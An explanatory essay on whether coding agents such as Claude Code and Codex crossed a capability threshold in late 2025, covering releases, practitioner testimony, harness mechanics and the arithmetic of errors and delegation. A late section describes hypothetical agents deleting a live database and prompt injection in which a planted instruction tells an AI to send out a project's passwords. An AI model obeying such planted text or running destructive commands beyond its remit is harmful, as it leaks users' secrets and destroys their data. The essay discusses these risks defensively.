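# Did coding agents cross a capability threshold in late 2025?

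## What happened in late 2025, and who called it a threshold?

A coding agent is AI software that writes and changes programs directly on a user's machine. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the last weeks of 2025 and the first months of 2026, many experienced programmers said these tools had abruptly improved from clumsy assistants to something that could finish substantial pieces of work. They called the change an inflection point, a tipping point or a threshold, but they used these terms for several different claims and did not all give the same date or credit the same product.

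### Models, harnesses and agents

The *model* is the trained AI system, which takes in text or images and produces text. A model alone cannot open a file or run a program. Someone who asks for code in a chat window has to copy the answer into a project, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. The *harness* is conventional software that automates these steps. It gives the model tools, runs the commands that appear in the model's output, and manages how much of the history the model receives. Many writers call it a "scaffold". A harness can be very simple. For the programming tests in *Claude 4*, its May 2025 announcement of two new models, Anthropic used one tool that runs commands and one that edits a file by replacing one string of text with another.

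An *agent* is a model and a harness working in a loop, where the model gets the result of each action before the next one. A coding agent uses this loop to write software. Definitions of "agent" vary. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required write access to a computer, the ability to choose tools, and at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. They counted Claude Code as a general-purpose agent because it can use code to do many other jobs. Others reserve the word for something much closer to a human employee.

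Product names can obscure these distinctions. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude Opus 4.5 is one of the models that run in it. OpenAI uses "Codex" for both. Codex CLI is a harness that runs in a terminal, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a model that OpenAI trained to work in it. So a programmer who says that Claude Code got better in November may be describing a change in the model, the harness, or both.

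### The releases

Coding agents had been on sale for months by late 2025. Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, according to its *Release notes* for developers and the accompanying announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. The preview could already search and read code, edit files, write and run tests, and send changes to GitHub, the site where many programmers store their work. Anthropic said that in early testing Claude Code had completed tasks in one pass that would take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic made it generally available on 22 May. By then, one customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, had let Claude Opus 4 run on its own for seven hours to reorganise an open-source code base. These examples come from a vendor, and vendors pick favourable ones, but they show that long unattended runs were at least sometimes possible half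 a year before anyone spoke of a threshold.

| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude Code as a limited preview |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; Claude Code for general use |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 |
| 19 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
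| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5; changes to Claude Code |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| 18 December 2025 | Anthropic | A link between Claude Code and the Chrome browser |

Five of these models came out within thirty days. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which announced the first, is mostly about a warmer conversational manner and better instruction-following, with little to suggest a turning point in programming. Six days later, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) presented the new model as Google's most intelligent.

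GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the next day, was designed for long programming jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long job overflows it. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes training the model in "compaction", in which the agent prunes the history as the window fills, keeps the most important parts and continues in a fresh window. OpenAI said it had seen the model work on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. Claude Code already did something similar, summarising earlier turns when the window ran out.

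Most witnesses point to the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic called it the best model in the world for coding in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, and reported that its testers could now do things that had been nearly impossible with Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks before. The new model was also much cheaper than earlier versions of Opus, Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. It cost $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $25 per million of output, compared with $15 and $75 for Opus 4. Anthropic also removed the separate caps on Opus, so subscribers to two of its more expensive plans got roughly as many Opus tokens as they had previously had with Sonnet. On the same day, it updated the harness, Claude Code, so that "Plan Mode" asked clarifying questions and wrote a plan that the user could edit before the agent started work. A programmer who opened Claude Code on 25 November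 therefore had a new model, a revised harness, and lower prices or higher usage limits, and couldn't tell from experience alone which of these was responsible for what followed.

GPT-5.2 arrived last. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, but two influential accounts place the release in November. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django who blogs about AI tools, wrote on 4 January of "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" as an inflection point (Willison, 2026). Martin Fowler, a veteran writer on software engineering, repeated the error in May in *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026). The date matters because only early testers could have been using GPT-5.2 in November, so any change that others credit to it must date from mid-December or later.

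### The witnesses

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, gave the most widely quoted testimony, though he had been a prominent sceptic only weeks earlier. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. Coacci (2025), reporting the interview for *Fortune*, quoted him as saying that agents were "cognitively lacking" and that the problems would take about a decade to work through. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents in November, and the reverse in December. He wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In late February 2026 he said that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a statement that Willison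 (2026) reproduced. He said the change had come specifically in December, not gradually, and attributed it to the models, which he found higher in quality and better at staying coherent and persisting through long tasks.

Karpathy's change of view was less than the complete reversal *The Decoder* presented, because he was applying two different standards. Willison (2025) pointed out at the time of the October interview that Karpathy was using "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern one might hire. The tools failed by that standard, and nothing he said in February implies that they had since met it. *The Decoder* reported in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* that he saw some practical benefit in Codex and Claude Code even in October, and in November he did a fifth of his coding with such a tool. He also attached "a number of asterisks" to the February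 remark.

He also described what still went wrong. The agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, failed to ask for clarification, left dead code behind, and wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to watch them "like a hawk". He said the main effect on his own work was that he attempted more, including projects he would once have judged not worth the effort, and that working faster was secondary.

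Willison, by contrast, describes a change that doesn't require a leap. In his account, models get "incrementally better" until the improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and a whole set of harder programming problems becomes feasible. He took some time to reach this view. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison (2025) welcomed its lower price in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, whose title emphasized how hard it had become to judge new models. In December he used GPT-5.2 and Codex CLI to translate an HTML parser (a program that reads the code of web pages) from Python into JavaScript, with as little effort as he could manage. It took four and a half hours and went better than he expected. In January he told LeadDev, in *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026), that he was impressed by how the new models could go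 on calling tools for hours without getting worse. He suspected that the cause was reinforcement learning on code, which rewards a model for output that passes an automatic check, such as whether a program compiles.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agreed that something had happened but was puzzled by the timing. He had used coding agents heavily for six to nine months. In Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different*, written after the turn of the year, he reported a meaningful jump "over the last few weeks", yet Opus 4.5 had been available since 24 November, and the improvement in Claude Code seemed to him to have come weeks after that. He wrote that he would not be surprised if a small product change had produced large gains, "real (or perceived)". Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps record one change in the right period. From 18 December, programmers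 could build something with Claude Code in the terminal and have it tested in the Chrome browser, where Claude could read error messages directly. That would help with websites but do little for someone working on a database, and Lambert did not name it as the cause. It is also possible that users need a few weeks with a new model to learn what they can trust it with.

Gergely Orosz, a former engineer who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spent the winter break trying the new models on features he had been meaning to build for months. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) describes giving Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 medium-sized tasks and, to his surprise, putting a few hundred lines into live use after little more than prompting, reviewing and checking that tests passed. He called the November and December releases the "tipping point"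 at which AI became really good at generating code. Fowler said in May that Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness" had been a key moment, crediting the two together. He added that the Christmas holiday had reinforced the change because busy people finally had time to try the tools. *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) reports that Fowler and another veteran, Kent Beck, said at two industry gatherings in early 2026 that they had seen nothing shift so fast in their careers.

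Several others said similar things, though they gave different dates. Willison's *10 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”* collects some of these accounts. The writer and software executive Paul Ford told readers of *The New York Times* that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Max Woolf, a programmer and self-described sceptic of coding agents, concluded that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than models only months older. He had tried to make them fail by giving them jobs that would have taken him months, but they kept completing the jobs correctly. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the document software PSPDFKit, said the big step came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which would put it in mid-December and at OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

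Not everyone's work changed. At one of the two gatherings, Orosz met an embedded engineer, someone who programs the small computers inside devices, who was still writing more of his code by hand. He worked in C and in Assembly, a language one step removed from the processor's own instructions. Orosz had predicted at the start of the year that AI would write almost all code, so he had no motive to look for a counterexample. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one unnamed engineer, and Orosz reports how he worked, not that he denied the models had improved. Still, three months after Opus 4.5, this engineer had not seen a threshold crossed in his own work. Lambert's post describes a milder limit. He found the models far easier to use when building from scratch than inside a company's existing code, with its quality rules and its many steps before a change goes live.

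All this testimony deserves some weight, because these are people who know what programming work involves and who had used earlier versions of the same tools. Woolf and Karpathy had also been publicly doubtful, which makes it harder to put their reports down to wishful thinking. It is much weaker as a count of heads. Fowler quotes Willison, LeadDev quotes Willison and Orosz, and Willison's collection is by design a collection of people who agree. Programmers who noticed nothing in particular had no reason to write a post about it. (Staff of AI companies, among them Boris Cherny of Anthropic and Jaana Dogan of Google, made striking claims of their own in the same weeks.)

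### Four meanings of "threshold"

Woolf's "order of magnitude" and Willison's incremental gains cannot both describe the same improvement in capability, yet both men would say that a threshold had been crossed. They disagree partly over wording, because people use "threshold" for at least four separate claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One is a *jump in ability*, a rise in what agents can do that is larger than the earlier trend predicts. This is the most natural reading of Karpathy's "not gradually." To show such a jump, someone has to give the same tasks to a long series of models, fit a trend to the older ones, and find that the models of November and December lie above it by more than the measurement error. The harness should stay the same, or improvements to it will be mistaken for improvements in the model. Impressive feats aren't enough evidence, because a steady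 trend produces them too. Launch-day scores don't settle much either. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 80.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems, while GPT-5.1 had solved 76.3%, a difference of fewer than 20 problems. Whether that is a large step depends on how hard those problems were and how fast scores had been rising.

A *threshold of usefulness* is the level of ability above which delegating a task takes less time and money than doing it oneself, counting the time spent writing instructions, checking the result and fixing it, as well as the price of the tokens. Willison's invisible line is a threshold of this kind, and the experience behind Karpathy's switch from 20% to 80% probably is too. A tool can cross such a threshold while improving at the same pace as before. The right evidence is a comparison of the total time and money spent on the same sort of task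 before and after. It would have to be broken down by type of work, since the threshold differs from person to person. In December, delegation was worthwhile for Orosz's side features but not for the embedded engineer's Assembly. Programmers' estimates of time saved are a poor guide unless someone checks them against measured times.

Sometimes the gain comes from new tools or permissions while the model stays the same, a *change of access*. Running one model on the same tasks with and without the new tool tests this directly. Claude Code could already edit files and run commands in February 2025, so those abilities alone cannot explain a change nine months later. Later additions, such as the browser link of 18 December, could still be part of the explanation. Access can also change for one person at a time. A programmer who had only used a chat window and first tried a coding agent over Christmas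 gained file access and a new model at once. Ten months of development would feel like one leap to that person. The feeling would accurately reflect the change in their own tools, but it would not be evidence of what changed between October and December for people who already had them.

Finally, a *change in use* is a rise in how many people use a tool or in how much work they hand to it, whatever the cause. Counts of active users or the share of new code written by agents would show such a rise, if the figures were dated precisely enough to separate November from January, but they would not show why it happened. A price cut, higher usage limits and two weeks of free access can all raise use without any gain in ability, and all three coincided with the new models. Use can also rise as people get better at working with the tools. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb,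 told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models more effectively and that the tooling around them had improved. Use can also rise earlier than the public account suggests. On 19 November, five days before Opus 4.5 and three weeks before GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that 95% of its own engineers were already using Codex every week.

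## What does a model gain from file access and the power to act?

Coding agents had file access months before programmers spoke of a threshold, so access alone cannot explain the timing. It could still be part of the explanation, because it greatly expands what a model can do. A small repair job shows how.

### One failing test, with a chatbot and with an agent

Suppose an online shop runs on a program of 3,000 files. One of its automated tests simulates buying a $20 item with a 10% coupon and returning it, then checks that the refund is $18. The test fails because the program refunds $20.

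A programmer with a chatbot guesses that the fault is in refunds.py and pastes that file and the test into the chat window. The model rewrites the file to subtract `coupon.amount` from the price. The programmer copies the new version into the project and runs the test, which stops with a new error because coupons have no property called `amount`. The model never received the file that defines coupons, so it guessed a likely name. The programmer pastes the error into the chat, but the next version fails too. The programmer then finds the definition, which stores a percentage under the name `rate`, and pastes it in. The third version works. The model wrote all the code, but the programmer chose the files, copied text between the chat and the project, and ran every test.

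A programmer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing test". The agent runs the test, and the error message points to refunds.py. It searches the project for "coupon", finds the definition in another file, reads both files and edits one. The test now passes. The agent then runs the project's other tests and finds that its edit broke one, because orders without a coupon now cause a crash. It adds a check for that case, runs all the tests again and reports what it changed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists much the same steps for this request.

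The model itself still only produces text. Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains how the harness acts on that text in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of the available tools, and a few facts about the computer, such as the current folder. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

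### Finding the right code

In the chatbot version, most of the trouble came from one missing file. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how serious this problem is in real projects. It collected 2,294 issues that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects, and counted an issue as solved if the project's tests passed after the model's change. The average project had 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the programmers' own fix changed about 33 lines in one or two files.

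The models in this experiment couldn't open files or run anything. A keyword search picked out files that shared words with the problem report, and the model had one attempt to write a fix from them. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. Claude 2, the best model tested, solved 1.96% of the problems. When the limit rose to 50,000 tokens, the search found the right files more often, but Claude 2 solved only 1.22%, apparently because the relevant lines were harder to find among the extra code.

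Jimenez and colleagues also gave models the right files directly. Claude 2 solved 4.8% with the full files and 5.9% when they were cut down to the lines around the real fix. Claude 3 Opus, a later model, went from 3.79% with the keyword search to 9.39% with the shortened files, so knowing where to look more than doubled its score. The test is generous, since nobody repairing a program knows in advance which lines will change. An agent has to work that out, but it can do so in stages, as in the refund example, where the error message led to a file, the file to a name, and the name to a definition.

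### Feedback from running the code

SWE-agent, a research system from May 2024 (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), let models work on the same problems in a loop, with simple commands for searching a project, viewing 100 lines of a file at a time, replacing a range of lines and running programs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the problems with SWE-agent, up from 1.31% with the keyword search. Claude 3 Opus rose from 3.79% to 10.46%.

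These are the right figures for judging the effect of access, because the model stays the same. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, compares SWE-agent's 12.5% with Claude 2's 1.96%, which mixes the effect of the harness with a change of model.

In successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo, the agent usually began by searching for the faulty code or writing a short script to reproduce the bug. From about the fifth step on, its two most common actions were editing a file and running Python. Running the script after an edit showed whether the edit had worked. In a chat window, a model gets that information only if the user provides it.

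It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from this feedback and how much from finding the code. Claude 3 Opus solved 9.39% of the problems when it was given the right lines but could not act, and 10.46% as an agent that had to find them. Better searching might therefore explain most of its improvement. However, the model may have solved different problems in the two set-ups, and the agent had no hint about where the fix belonged.

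Feedback also has limits. Yang and colleagues used another model to classify the failures on a subset of 300 problems, and it attributed 52% of them to fixes that were wrong or too narrow. A test catches only the faults it checks for. If the shop had no test for orders without a coupon, the agent would have stopped after its first edit and left a program that crashed on ordinary refunds. The agents also didn't always recover from mistakes they could see. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed try. Such errors add up over a long task.

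### Notes on disk and subagents

A new session starts with an empty context window, so the model retains nothing about the project from earlier sessions. Disk access lets it reload information saved in files. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, a text file where users write facts and instructions that apply every time. For the shop, they might write that all prices are in cents and that one folder is off limits. Claude Code also keeps its own notes about things like the user's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

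Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he added a reminder to CLAUDE.md whenever the model made a mistake or did something he disliked. He thought this was the beginning of models "feeling like they're continually learning". The model has not learned in the usual sense, because its parameters stay the same. But a user who sees it avoid last week's mistake may not notice the difference, and the notes accumulate over weeks of use. This could be one reason a tool seems to improve some time after its release.

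An agent can also hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second run of a model with its own context window. To find every place where the shop calculates a refund, a subagent might read forty files and return a list of three. The forty files never enter the main agent's window. But the main agent gets only a summary, so the rest of its work won't account for anything the subagent overlooked or left out.

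### Trimming the context and asking permission

Since the harness adds the result of every tool call to the prompt, a long job eventually needs compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Bolin says that users of an early version of Codex had to start compaction with a typed command, and that by January 2026 it happened automatically. Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and the most important code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

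SWE-agent used a cruder method in 2024, keeping the last five results in full and reducing each older one to a single line. Trimming can help even when there is room in the context window, because old results can distract the model or show a file as it was before an edit.

The harness also determines which actions need the user's approval. Codex runs its commands in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which folders they can change and whether they can reach the network. The opening prompt describes these limits and states when the model should request permission. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and each command. Other modes let it edit files without asking, or restrict it to reading the project and writing a plan. In a newer automatic mode, a program called a classifier sorts actions into risky and safe, and blocks the risky ones without involving the user.

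Each time an agent asks for approval, it has to wait for the user to respond. Fixing the refund in manual mode might take half a dozen approvals, which is still less work than copying and pasting, but the user has to stay at the computer. An agent that runs for hours needs broad permission in advance.

### Why commands came before clicks

Some agents work through the screen instead. Anthropic introduced this ability for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and explained the method in *Developing a computer use model*. The model receives a screenshot and works out how many pixels the cursor has to move horizontally and vertically to reach the correct button. The harness then moves the mouse and takes another screenshot. Because the model receives only a series of still pictures, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, it misses any message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. The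 model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, where people generally score 70 to 75%.

The same model solved 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta*. The two scores show that a model could be useful in a code base while it was still bad at using a mouse. The tests contain different tasks, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure the advantage of text over clicks.

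A text command names its target exactly, whereas a click can land next to it. The command's output is text that the model can process directly. One command can rename a thousand files, which would take thousands of clicks. Much of what matters on a computer also never appears on the screen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,000 desktop tasks, uses programs that inspect each application's internal data, because a screenshot can look right when the underlying file is wrong. Coding agents routinely run checks of this kind.

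Later experiments show that agents do not always work better through text than through a screen. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 440 identical tasks in 18 applications to agents that used only the screen and agents that used only commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. The command-line agents did worse mostly because they lacked suitable commands. The ready-made set could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the researchers checked. Success rose to 69.3% when the researchers added commands for the missing operations, but this is an upper limit because they used the answer checks to decide what to add. They also barred the command-line agents from writing their own scripts or editing files directly, which a coding agent normally does when no suitable command exists.

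Agents gain the most from using commands instead of the screen when a task involves many items. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks, in about half as many steps, with the widest gaps in filtering and adding up many entries. The tasks came from a set designed to favour commands, so the result shows where commands help but not how much they help in general. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to switch between commands and the screen. It scored 16.8 percentage points higher on OSWorld than with the screen alone and took 57% fewer steps.

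Programming suits commands unusually well because source code is text, and programmers have spent decades building commands to search it, run it, test it and undo changes to it. An agent in a terminal can use all of these tools, while an agent that edits video or designs a poster often has to use the screen. Anthropic calls screen control the "broadest and slowest" way of working with an application, and has Claude Code try dedicated connections, shell commands and the browser first.

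### Access before late 2025

The main kinds of access were all available by the spring of 2025.

| Date | System | Files it could reach | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's Code Interpreter | Copies that the user uploaded | Run Python in an isolated environment |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent | A whole project | Search, edit, and run Linux commands |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Whatever it could open on the screen | Move the mouse, click and type |
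| February 2025 | Claude Code | The project on the user's own machine | Search, edit, and run commands and tests |

Researchers had described the underlying loop before any of these products existed. Canale and Soulis trace it to ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer, in which a model learned when to call outside programs. OpenAI brought the loop to ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, which it announced in *ChatGPT plugins*. The model could write a Python program, have it run, and build on the result later in the conversation. Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) reported that OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to subscribers in July 2023. Users could upload an entire code base as a compressed file, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But they could upload only 100 megabytes, the copy sat on OpenAI's computers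 without an internet connection, and they had to copy the results back to their own project.

Claude Code removed that last step by working where the project already was. OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April. By then Anthropic had published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services such as databases. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Access kept widening through 2025, but the analysis describes a fifteen-month trend, with no sign of a break in November.

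Established users of coding agents already had tools that could read files and run commands, so access cannot explain why they noticed a change over the winter. Only people who switched from a chat window to an agent gained those abilities then. Permissions complicate this a little, because users can widen an agent's access without a new release. A programmer who has approved every command for months may decide to let the agent run alone, and then gets more work out of the same tool. People are more likely to do that once they see fewer mistakes, in which case the wider access is itself a result of better models.

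Access also helps some models more than others. The same harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's SWE-bench score more than ninefold and Claude 3 Opus's less than threefold, partly, no doubt, because Yang and colleagues had designed it around GPT-4 Turbo. They also tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but found them too weak as agents to include. Anthropic similarly saw computer use mainly as a way for models to apply skills they already had. Tools available since February could therefore have become much more useful when a better model arrived in November. The tools would then have been necessary for the change but would not explain why it came in November.

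### What acting can cost

Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can do harm directly. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when someone acts on it. An agent generally runs with its user's privileges, so unless a sandbox or permission rule stops it, it can delete anything the user can. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's refunds concludes that old test data are to blame and runs a command that empties the database. If a settings file points that command at the live database, it will delete the customers' orders.

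Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can return to an earlier version. These copies don't protect databases or other remote systems. For those, Anthropic tells users to rely on the permission settings, which stop a destructive command only if a rule forbids it or the person approving it notices what it does. Codex's sandbox is also incomplete, since it covers the commands that Codex runs itself but not the tools that a user connects through MCP, which have to enforce their own limits.

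Anthropic had a minor accident of this kind in 2024, while it was preparing to launch computer use. During filming of a demonstration, Claude stopped a long screen recording with one wrong click, and all the footage was lost.

Agents can also go wrong because of what they read. The model receives the user's request, files and web pages in the same prompt, and it may follow an instruction from a file as though the user had given it. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions where an agent will find them, a technique known as *prompt injection*. A code library the shop relies on might contain an instruction for any AI system to send the project's passwords to a certain address. In a chat window, the worst likely result is a strange answer, but an agent with access to the files and the network could send the passwords. Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which agents with tools obeyed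 planted instructions in a substantial share of cases.

The danger was known as early as 2023, when testers OpenAI had asked to attack its plugins found ways to use them for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent email. OpenAI cut Code Interpreter off from the internet, accepting that this would make it less useful. Coding agents often need the internet to download libraries or read documentation, so their users face the same trade-off between safety and usefulness on machines that hold their own files. They have had little published evidence to help them decide. Only four of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

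## Can steady improvement make a tool suddenly useful?

Under Willison's idea of an "invisible capability line", gradual gains are enough to make a tool suddenly useful. This is plausible because success on a long task can rise quickly while the error rate on each step falls slowly, and a modest rise in success can be enough to make a task worth delegating. But the same arithmetic limits how sudden the change can be and how many people should notice it at once.

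### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is then *pⁿ*. At 97% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 50-step task about 22% of the time; at 99%, about 61%. An improvement that is barely noticeable in single steps can therefore take the agent from usually failing at whole tasks to usually completing them.

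| Accuracy per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 97% | 86% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 78% | 37% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate the longest task that an agent completes half the time. That length is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is 23 steps when *p* is 97% and 69 steps when it is 99%. Cutting the error rate to a third triples the length, so the length keeps doubling if the error rate keeps halving.

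In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. He assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. METR had found that the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time was doubling every seven months.

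At that pace, compounding alone does not make improvement very sudden. If error rates halve every seven months, going from 97% to 99% takes eleven months, and success on any one task never rises by more than four percentage points in a month. A faster trend would make the rise steeper. Users also get each release's improvement all at once, because the model stays the same between releases.

Success doesn't always fall this steeply with length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that a constant failure rate gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while in the rest strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a much flatter curve when experienced workers judged AI answers to thousands of text-based tasks from many occupations. A task that took ten times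 as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and with a curve that flat, steady progress feels gradual. These were single written answers, which may not depend on a long chain of correct steps the way a working program does.

### When agents repair their own mistakes

The agent that fixed the shop's refunds broke another test along the way, then noticed and repaired it. The simple formula, *pⁿ*, would count that run as a failure, so it underestimates the success rate of agents that repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 3% of steps but repairs half of those mistakes, only 1.5% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 50 steps is 47% instead of 22%.

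A model that can repair its mistakes can improve by making fewer of them and by repairing more of them, and the two effects multiply. If mistakes fall from 3% to 2% of steps and the share repaired rises from half to three-quarters, lasting errors fall from 1.5% to 0.5% of steps. The chance of finishing a 50-step task without a lasting error then rises from 47% to 78%.

Something similar happened between two Claude models during 2025. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' mistakes on a largely shared set of desktop tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs and repaired 45.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, made 343 errors in 339 runs and repaired 65.9%. Smaller improvements in the error rate and the repair rate combined to cut unrepaired errors threefold, from about 1.05 per run to 0.35. The agents in the study completed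 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, but only 18% of those on which they repaired some, about the same as when they repaired none. One unrepaired error was often enough to make a task fail, as the formula assumes, though easier tasks may also have made both repair and completion more likely.

Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later, except for "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Errors that cause more errors lower the success rate below *pⁿ*. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence between steps can also raise the share of tasks completed, because if errors are concentrated in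 a few very bad runs, most of the other runs contain none.

It is hard to tell which effect dominates. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, because a more flexible curve suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's curves can't establish this. A failure rate that was constant within every task would still appear to decline if some tasks were harder than others, because the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the easier ones. In Zhao's experiments, asking two models for twice as many steps made them less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The figures of 22% and 61% are therefore only illustrations, but small changes in the rate of unrepaired errors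 can still make a large difference on long tasks.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, and writing the instructions and checking the agent's result takes *r* minutes in total. Let *p* now stand for the chance that the agent gets the whole task right. If the user catches every failure and redoes the task by hand, delegating takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes on average. Delegating therefore saves time on average when *p* is greater than *r/T*.

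An agent saves a user time on a one-hour task, on average, if it succeeds more than a third of the time and the user spends 20 minutes on instructions and checking. For a user who spends 40 minutes, it has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If the success rate rises from 22% to 61%, the first user goes from losing 7 minutes per task to saving 16. The second user still loses about 4 minutes and has no reason to switch.

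The break-even point is the same if the user keeps trying until the agent succeeds, because a success then takes *r/p* on average. *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a sceptical blog post, uses this version and argues that people misjudge both quantities. They remember the ten-minute prompt that saved four hours and forget the failed prompts before it, so they may think a tool has become worth using when it hasn't.

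Delegating a task saves *pT* − *r* on average, where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *T* is the time the task takes a person and *r* is the time spent reviewing the model's attempt. This quantity rises smoothly through zero, so a model just past break-even saves almost no time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took experts about seven hours on average and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, so delegation breaks even when the model beats the human expert about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of comparisons, and using it would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their unaided speed. o4-mini won 29.1%, which would have raised their speed to 1.02 times the unaided level, and GPT-5 won 39.0%, which would have raised it to 1.12 times. Delegation therefore becomes worthwhile between GPT-4o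 and o4-mini, but few people would notice the 2% gain from o4-mini.

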